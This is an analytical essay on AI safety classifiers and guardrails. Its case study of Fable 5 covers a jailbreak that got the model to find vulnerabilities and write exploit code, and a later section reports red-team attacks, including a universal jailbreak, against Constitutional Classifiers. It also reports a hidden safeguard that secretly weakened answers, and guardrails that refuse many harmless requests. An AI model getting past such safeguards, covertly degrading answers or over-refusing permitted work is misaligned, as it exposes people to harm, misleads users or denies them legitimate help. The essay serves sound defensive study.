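A guardrail built on a language model can decode some of these codes, which a list of forbidden words can't do. This helps less if the guardrail is much weaker than the assistant, because the assistant may be able to decode requests that the guardrail can't. Checking the whole conversation, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, at least gives the guardrail access to the explanation of the code. Social media companies are adopting similar technology. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the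 company has begun using more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. These systems could handle context better, but they could also have some of the weaknesses of LLM judges.

Complaint abuse is less relevant to private AI conversations because strangers have no post to report. An attacker who wants to get a legitimate user blocked needs another method, such as planting text in a document the assistant will read or poisoning the guardrail's training data.

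Attackers can automate attempts against either kind of system, but an AI assistant answers each request immediately, so a program can easily revise a failed prompt and try again. The provider can respond by limiting or suspending the attacker's account.

The value of an imperfect filter also depends on how the harm occurs. Each additional viewer of a shooting video adds to the harm, so blocking 80% of copies can prevent a large share of it. But someone seeking weapon instructions from an AI model may need only one complete answer, and may eventually get it by rewording the request. The evidence from social media is therefore more encouraging for AI misuse that depends on volume, such as mass-produced harassment or spam, than for misuse in which a single success could do most of the damage.

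## What happens when a model's release depends on its classifiers?

In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model it considered too dangerous to release without filters. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 had extra classifiers to keep its most dangerous hacking and biology skills out of reach. Three days after the release, following a report that researchers had bypassed those classifiers, the US government restricted both models, and Anthropic shut them down for all customers.

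### Fallback to a weaker model

Fable 5's extra classifiers screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on frontier AI, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic's apps send a flagged request to an older, weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and notify the user. This fallback is optional for software that calls the model through the API.

Fallback makes false positives less disruptive, because a student whose biology question sets off a classifier still gets an answer. Developers can therefore tolerate more false positives more easily. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these the "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only harmless material. Anthropic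 reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

The company had built these safeguards quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Outside and internal testers then spent thousands of hours attacking the new safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

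### Nineteen days offline

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier |

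The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether or not they were in the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

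### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most and considered the US response outsized, but conceded that it knew very little about the specifics.

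These comparisons are good evidence that the material in Amazon's report was nearly useless to an attacker, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced. Many models can find easy vulnerabilities, but officials may have worried that the technique would also work on harder ones, which the underlying model finds better than any other model does. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to this model, but did not describe any attempt to use the technique on harder targets.

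The exploit code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that the jailbreak reached only into the safety margin. In a July post about its safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects Fable 5's classifiers to block. If the demonstration counts as exploit development, the classifiers failed to block something they were supposed to, even if the result was harmless.

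### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Guardrails can do much worse on unfamiliar prompts, as Young's tests showed, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new technique.

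When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, the user may therefore get much the same answer as before. This fits the purpose of fallback, which is to withhold only what the stronger model adds. But it also means the new classifier mainly protects against harder work that the technique might have unlocked, a possibility Anthropic's published comparisons don't rule out.

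The tradeoff was more false positives during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many. If the new classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.5% of requests, a programmer who sent 200 a day would lose the stronger model about one more time each day.

Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for the next version. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, but not develop exploits. Finding vulnerabilities was permitted by September, although it had been part of the reason for a suspension in June.

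### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had caused a separate dispute before the suspension. Unlike the model's other safeguards, the one against frontier AI development at launch let the model answer the requests it detected, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers less useful and did not tell the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

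The classifiers target work such as building the infrastructure for training large models or designing AI chips. According to the current system card, their aim is to avoid helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States.

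Some critics objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best tools for his research in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. He thought the lab with the leading model should be the one to stop using it for such work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

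Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which allows a quick release with very few false positives. This argument has some merit, since attacks such as AVHunter depend on seeing each verdict.

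But because the verdict was hidden, users could not report false positives. Someone who got a weakened answer to a harmless question would probably blame the model or the wording of the question. Outsiders therefore had no good way to check Anthropic's claim that there were very few false positives. The damage to trust could also go well beyond 0.03% of traffic, because anyone working on AI had reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. A rival lab with its own experts might have noticed the drop in quality by comparing Fable 5 with other models, but a student was much less likely to.

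Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests do. The company warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### When one flaw stops the whole service

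The suspension shows another drawback of depending on classifiers. Anthropic considered Fable 5 acceptable to release publicly only because the classifiers separated it from Mythos 5. Once officials doubted that separation, they treated both models alike, and people who used Fable 5 for translation or accounting also lost access.

Under the removal test, Anthropic would have released the same model without classifiers, which would have given the government even more reason to step in. The realistic alternative was to keep the model restricted, which would have left the public with no service to lose. The classifiers made the release possible, but making permission depend on them left the service open to interruption.

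How often that happens depends on what counts as a reason to suspend. Suppose 1,000 people independently look for flaws, and each has a 0.5% chance of finding a narrow jailbreak in a given month. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

To bring this down to 10%, the developer would have to make the classifiers nearly 50 times as hard to get past. Real searches are not independent, but the calculation supports Anthropic's objection that suspending models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It also means inviting more people to test a model would make a suspension more likely.

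A competitor or a hostile state could exploit such a rule by finding a harmless flaw and reporting it as a dangerous one. This would be an attack on the model's availability, and nobody would have to misuse the model to carry it out. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Amazon intended this, and Amazon helped Anthropic review the evidence. What happened to Fable 5 may also have affected other developers. Techzine reported that OpenAI chose a staggered release for its GPT-5.6 models, apparently in response.

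### Would a severity scale help?

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A rating combines four scores:

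- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's finding would probably have received this rating. Such a scale could have given officials and the company a common way to discuss the finding before anyone shut down the service.

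The draft scale would not have settled the main disagreement, however, because officials who suspected that the technique could do more than the report showed could have given it a higher score for capability gain. The draft also lets assessors raise the final level if they think the scores understate the risk, but never lower it. That is sensible for a novel attack that does not fit the scale well, but it gives a developer little protection against an overcautious regulator. The draft also does not commit a government to a specific response at each level.

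The scale also measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been serious, but one that reveals it today would score zero because every scanner can detect it. By autumn 2026, the baseline had already risen for more advanced work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts in a test, compared with 56 for Mythos. Some jailbreaks of Fable 5 would therefore score lower now than in June.

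This makes sense for deciding whether one more jailbreak adds to the danger. But it also means that a flaw in one company's safeguards is rated less serious whenever another company releases a comparable model with weak safeguards, even though attackers then have more options.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar framework that scores four factors from 0 to 3. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. A standard shared by several companies would be harder to dismiss as one developer's defence of its own product, but the companies that wrote this one all have an interest in keeping their models available.

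A scale also can't help until the right people know about a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It has also offered the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, so officials can find flaws before a release, when a delay doesn't cut off anyone already using the model.

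There is no agreement yet on what should happen after a jailbreak is rated. For a low-level jailbreak, a regulator could set a deadline for a fix and leave the service running. For a more serious one, it could require the developer to send all cybersecurity work to a weaker model, if officials trusted the classifiers to recognise such work. The regulator would suspend the service entirely only if officials did not trust the classifiers, or if attackers were already using a dangerous jailbreak. An independent body would have to assign the ratings, because developers have a reason to understate a flaw's severity and officials who expect to be blamed for an attack have a reason to overstate it.

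## Do safety layers remove more risk than they add?

Anthropic released Fable 5 only because it had put classifiers in front of the model, and the model then went offline because of doubts about those classifiers. A developer deciding whether such layers are worth having needs to know how much harm they stop that nothing else would, and how much they cause.

### How much harm classifiers stop

The best evidence for safety layers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put one classifier on the input of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another on its output, then tested the system with thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The table shows their results alongside those for the successor that Cunningham and colleagues built, with figures from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

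| | Refusal training only | 2025 classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated jailbreaks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% | No comparable test |
| Refusals added in ordinary use | – | 0.38 points | 0.05% of requests |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Serious weaknesses per million test queries | – | 18.7 | 5.1 |

The progress between the two generations is less certain than it looks. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, comparing the newer system's 0.05% with the older system's 0.38 percentage points. But the 0.38 came from only 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's 2025 announcement. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused 0.073% of requests in production traffic, so the real drop may be closer to a third. The last row also uses that version, and its 5.1 is based on a single weakness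 found in about 198,000 queries. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four on average, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

The fall from 86% to 4.4% is too large for chance to explain. However, nobody revised those jailbreaks after the classifiers blocked them, as a real attacker would. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get the guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the test.

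Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from an earlier round of human testing. About 16% of the prompts got a harmful answer from a model with no safety training, and 14% from one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped three-quarters of what the input classifier had missed. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a system that refuses so many requests will also stop many attacks.

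The benefit extends beyond Anthropic's system. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an open-source pipeline in which a language model is given a few examples and then checks both the request and the answer. The pipeline cut attack success to 0% on ClearHarm, a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. Researchers later defeated both kinds of defence with attacks designed for them. A score of 0% is therefore good evidence that a defence stops the attacks tested, but much weaker evidence that it will stop new ones.

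An imperfect layer can still greatly hinder an attacker who needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a multi-step scientific process. Based on their most successful tester, they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step and only partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would break the independence assumption, which is why Anthropic concentrates on preventing such jailbreaks.

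### Layers that miss the same requests

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, together they miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If all three layers miss the same requests, together they miss 10%, and two of them add nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about AI safety methods. Ten methods that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

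Real layers usually fall somewhere in between. For two layers that judge the same request, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of harmful requests that both miss as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures. With miss rates of 10%, both layers miss 1% of requests if ρ is 0, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1.

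A fairly unreliable layer can therefore be a better addition than a more reliable one. Suppose a developer already has a classifier that misses 10% of harmful requests. If they add another that misses 10%, and the two classifiers' misses have a correlation of 0.8, 8.2% of harmful requests would get past both. Adding one that misses 20% but fails independently would reduce that to 2%. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour methods with unusual weaknesses over more reliable methods that fail under the same conditions as existing ones.

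Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for this. They compared two text classifiers with a linear probe, using about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The better classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the other classifier's. Pairing that classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing it with the other classifier, and used less compute. The researchers chose how to weight each pair on the same data they used to score it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but the pair with the probe did almost as well with equal weights.

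Those attacks were stored, so they could not adapt to the probe. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, a probe on a small model blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the prompts from an automated search that could check the probe's output during the search. Layers that fail independently against one attacker may all fail against another who knows more about them.

### Seven layers tested together

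Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak refusal training. One was an eight-billion-parameter guard model that checked both requests and answers. The others were two probes, two filters for odd-looking text, an instruction that encouraged the model to refuse, and a method that ran several slightly scrambled copies of each prompt and took a majority vote.

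| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six layers | 57% | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |

Adding the other six layers to the guard model lowered attack success by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance, and more than tripled refusals of harmless requests. Those requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. A developer who judged safety by the number of layers would have thought the full system much safer than the guard model alone.

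Testing each layer separately also failed to predict how the layers would perform together. Based on the attacks that each of the six weaker layers missed by itself, the researchers predicted that 47% of attacks would get past all six, but 57% did. They also predicted that the seven-layer system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Of the 100 harmless prompts, the system refused 23 that no layer had refused alone, because some layers changed the prompt or the model's instructions and other layers then acted on the result.

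The layers often failed on the same harmful tasks, but much of this overlap arose because the model answered some harmful requests more readily than others. Two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model also succeeded on many of the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of layers had a measurably higher correlation. The overlap therefore doesn't prove that the layers shared a flaw.

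The study used small, old models, and a different set of layers would have given different figures. A second attack method got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. On Llama 2, which has stronger refusal training, the seven-layer system stopped every attack but also refused every harmless prompt.

### How safeguards can cause accidents

The 23 unexpected refusals resemble a problem that the sociologist Charles Perrow described after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. His book *Normal Accidents* argues that engineers can't make some systems safe by adding warnings and safeguards, because each addition makes the system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

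Perrow considers accidents most likely where parts interact in unexpected ways and faults spread before anyone can stop them. A fault can spread this way when an AI agent must wait for an LLM judge's verdict before acting, since a delay in the judge immediately stops the agent. A filter that only records suspicious requests for later review avoids this problem because the assistant keeps working if the filter breaks.

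After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. One danger is a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats several protections at once. For example, each new guard could be an insider who helps the attackers. Guards may also work less carefully because they expect others to notice a problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel better protected may take more risks, which he calls overcompensation.

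Guardrails built on the same model as the assistant can share its weaknesses, and one insider who poisons a shared dataset could weaken several classifiers. A person who approves an agent's commands may stop reading them because an AI judge has already checked them. Anthropic deliberately overcompensated when it released Fable 5, accepting the risk of a more dangerous model because it had classifiers to protect against misuse. That can be a good exchange if the protection works, since the public gets a more useful model, but the classifiers did not simply make an existing product safer.

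Sagan's argument shows that more protection can backfire, but not that it usually does. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the result depends heavily on how much each new guard weakens the others. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each one added. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from these assumptions.

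| Effect of each new guard on the effectiveness of all | 1 guard | 2 guards | 3 guards | 5 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 15 points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 56% | 0% |
| Multiply by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Multiply by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Nobody knew which row was closest to reality. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later reported a computer simulation that supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error, but its results also depend on its assumptions. Bunn recommended collecting data from mock attacks designed by people outside the guard force, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. He also pointed out that a larger force can use protections that a small one can't, such as requiring two people for every critical task.

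AI developers can run such tests much more cheaply than nuclear plant operators can. They can attack the same system thousands of times with and without a layer to find out which curve applies.

### Precedents from security software

Security products have in several cases made computers vulnerable to attack. Antivirus software has to open suspicious files in many formats, often with extensive rights over the machine. In 2016, Google security researcher Tavis Ormandy showed that flaws in Symantec's scanning engine could let an attacker take over a computer by sending it an email. The victim did not have to open the message, because the scanner opened it automatically. This case passes the removal test, since the file would have stayed unopened without the scanner.

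Some antivirus products and company firewalls also inspect encrypted web traffic. They decrypt the HTTPS connection between a browser and a website, look for malware, and encrypt it again. The browser can then check only its connection to the security product, so it cannot warn the user if the product accepts a forged certificate or uses weak encryption on its connection to the website. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric et al., 2017) found that between 32% and 97% of intercepted connections had become less secure, depending on where the traffic was measured.

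The largest failure involved no attacker and began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Windows software. The update made the software look for a 21st input value when it had only 20. Because the software ran in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

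These cases show that the damage from a faulty protection depends on what it can reach and how many people use it. They don't show that security software does more harm than good, because nobody can list the infections it prevented to compare them with the cancelled flights. A guardrail that runs in a separate process and returns only a verdict can't take over the machine the way Symantec's scanner could. But it can still stop the service if nothing works without its verdict, and a fault in a classifier shared by thousands of companies would affect all of them at once.

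### Why counting components doesn't measure risk

It seems natural to measure added exposure by counting the new ways into a system. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed a more careful measure in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They divide what an attacker can use into methods (the functions that receive or send data), channels (such as network connections) and stored data that the system reads or writes. For each item, they estimate how much damage an attacker could do through it and how much effort it takes to reach, then add up the ratios:

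total = Σ (damage potential / effort).

Each category has one total, and damage potential and effort are both estimated from the program itself. A method that runs with administrator rights has high damage potential, and one that only an administrator can call takes a lot of effort to reach.

Counting the functions that safety layers add is a worse measure of risk than weighing how much damage each function allows and how easily an attacker can reach it. LiteLLM's guardrail tester and a thumbs-down button each add one function, but an ordinary user can do very little damage with the button. An attacker who broke out of the tester's sandbox could gain control of the whole server, and the tester was easy to reach if the operator had left the example key in place.

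The metric can't always show which of two systems has the larger attack surface, because it gives three separate totals. When Manadhata and Wing compared two popular FTP servers, one had the larger total for methods and the other for data. The totals also don't measure how many mistakes the code contains. A classifier that misses half of all harmful requests has the same measured attack surface as one that misses 1%, if both run with the same rights and accept the same inputs.

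The metric also leaves out a guardrail's benefits. Deleting a filter always reduces the attack surface, even if the filter was stopping a thousand attacks a day. Developers can use the metric to compare two ways of building the same guardrail, but not to decide whether to have one.

### Comparing harm prevented with harm added

Comparing the harm a safety layer prevents with the harm it causes requires measuring different kinds of harm on one scale. This example uses invented numbers and measures harm in wrongful blocks, where one unit is the harm of refusing one harmless request. A service handles a million requests a day, and a proposed layer would wrongly block 500 of them and stop 20 harmful requests that the existing system lets through.

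| Harm added in a year | Illustrative calculation | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked users | 500 a day × 365 days | 182,500 |
| Leak of stored conversations | 2% chance × 15,000 conversations × 100 units each | 30,000 |
| One-day outage | 5% chance × 1,000,000 requests | 50,000 |
| Total | | 262,500 |

The layer stops 7,300 harmful requests a year, so it breaks even if stopping one of them prevents as much harm as 36 wrongful blocks cause. Stopping a request for help making a nerve agent would easily meet that standard, but stopping a request for a rude poem about a colleague probably would not.

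The answer depends heavily on how much the layer overlaps with existing ones. If everything else stayed the same but the layer stopped only two harmful requests a day that the others missed, instead of 20, the break-even point would rise from 36 to 360. A layer's catch rate when tested alone is therefore a poor measure of its value.

Even a careful version of this calculation can overstate how much harm a block prevents, because the attacker may reword the request or switch to an open-weight model. An average also hides rare disasters, and for biological weapons nearly all the expected harm may come from one success in many millions of requests. The people whose harmless requests are refused are often not the ones who benefit. A chemistry student, for example, gains little personally from a filter that stops someone else's attack. The calculation is most useful for showing which estimate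 matters most. In this example, knowing how many additional attacks the layer stops would be much more valuable than refining the chance of a leak.

### Fixes that work against each other

Many fixes for guardrail weaknesses make another problem worse. For example, layers that miss different attacks stop more of them in combination, but they also tend to block different harmless requests. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1% if they make the same mistakes and almost 3% if their mistakes are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the layer most different from the others can therefore add the most wrongly blocked requests for ordinary users.

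A developer could require two layers to agree before blocking anything. If the layers' mistakes were independent, this would cut a 1% false positive rate to 0.01%, but it would also raise a 10% miss rate to 19%. Cunningham and colleagues use a compromise in which a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether to block it. This works well if the probe rarely misses an attack, because the stronger classifier never receives what the probe lets through.

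Clear reasons for a refusal help a blocked biology student rephrase a question or appeal, but they help an attacker in the same way. The operator can show everyone the broad category of the refusal, keep the numerical score private, and give a fuller explanation through an appeal that a person reviews. Appeals would be too slow for an attacker to use thousands of times, but they would also be too slow for a student with a deadline.

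Secrecy makes safety layers harder for outsiders to audit. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method to protect the system, which is reasonable, but most of the evidence that Anthropic's classifiers work comes from Anthropic. Independent testers could examine the full system under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often they got past it without revealing the method. The developer shouldn't be able to block publication, because then the public would learn only about the tests that went well.

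Fast updates leave less time to catch mistakes like the one in the CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million machines. The usual compromise is a staged release. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of those machines and waited two hours, roughly 85,000 would have crashed. But if attackers are already using a new jailbreak, the same delay leaves 99% of an AI service exposed. It makes sense to release a narrow, temporary block quickly and remove it automatically if refusals jump. A retrained classifier can change decisions on any subject, so it warrants a slower review.

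### When is another layer worth adding?

A layer is worth adding if it stops attacks that the rest of the system lets through, and if those attacks would do more harm than the layer causes. The developer has to test this on the whole system, with attackers who know about the new layer and with the kinds of harmless requests it is most likely to block. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, the guard model stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the other six layers, when added to it, stopped no additional attacks.

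More false positives are acceptable when the harm is more serious. Anthropic's probe and classifier look worthwhile for biological and chemical weapons because they refuse very few requests, require little extra computing, and make very damaging attacks less likely to succeed. The same refusal rate might not be worthwhile for blocking mild profanity.

The layer should also have no more access and keep no more data than its job requires. Its operator should choose in advance whether it fails open or closed, and be able to switch it off without stopping the whole service. A small team that can maintain and monitor only one guardrail is probably safer without a second.

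Developers need to repeat these tests because attackers adapt and the underlying model changes. A new model may refuse many of the requests an old filter was meant to catch, so the filter may end up blocking mainly harmless users. After a major change, developers should test the system with each layer removed in turn, and drop any layer whose absence makes no measurable difference to attacks. A small test could miss a real benefit against very rare and severe attacks, so a layer that causes users little trouble may be worth keeping even when there is little evidence that it helps.
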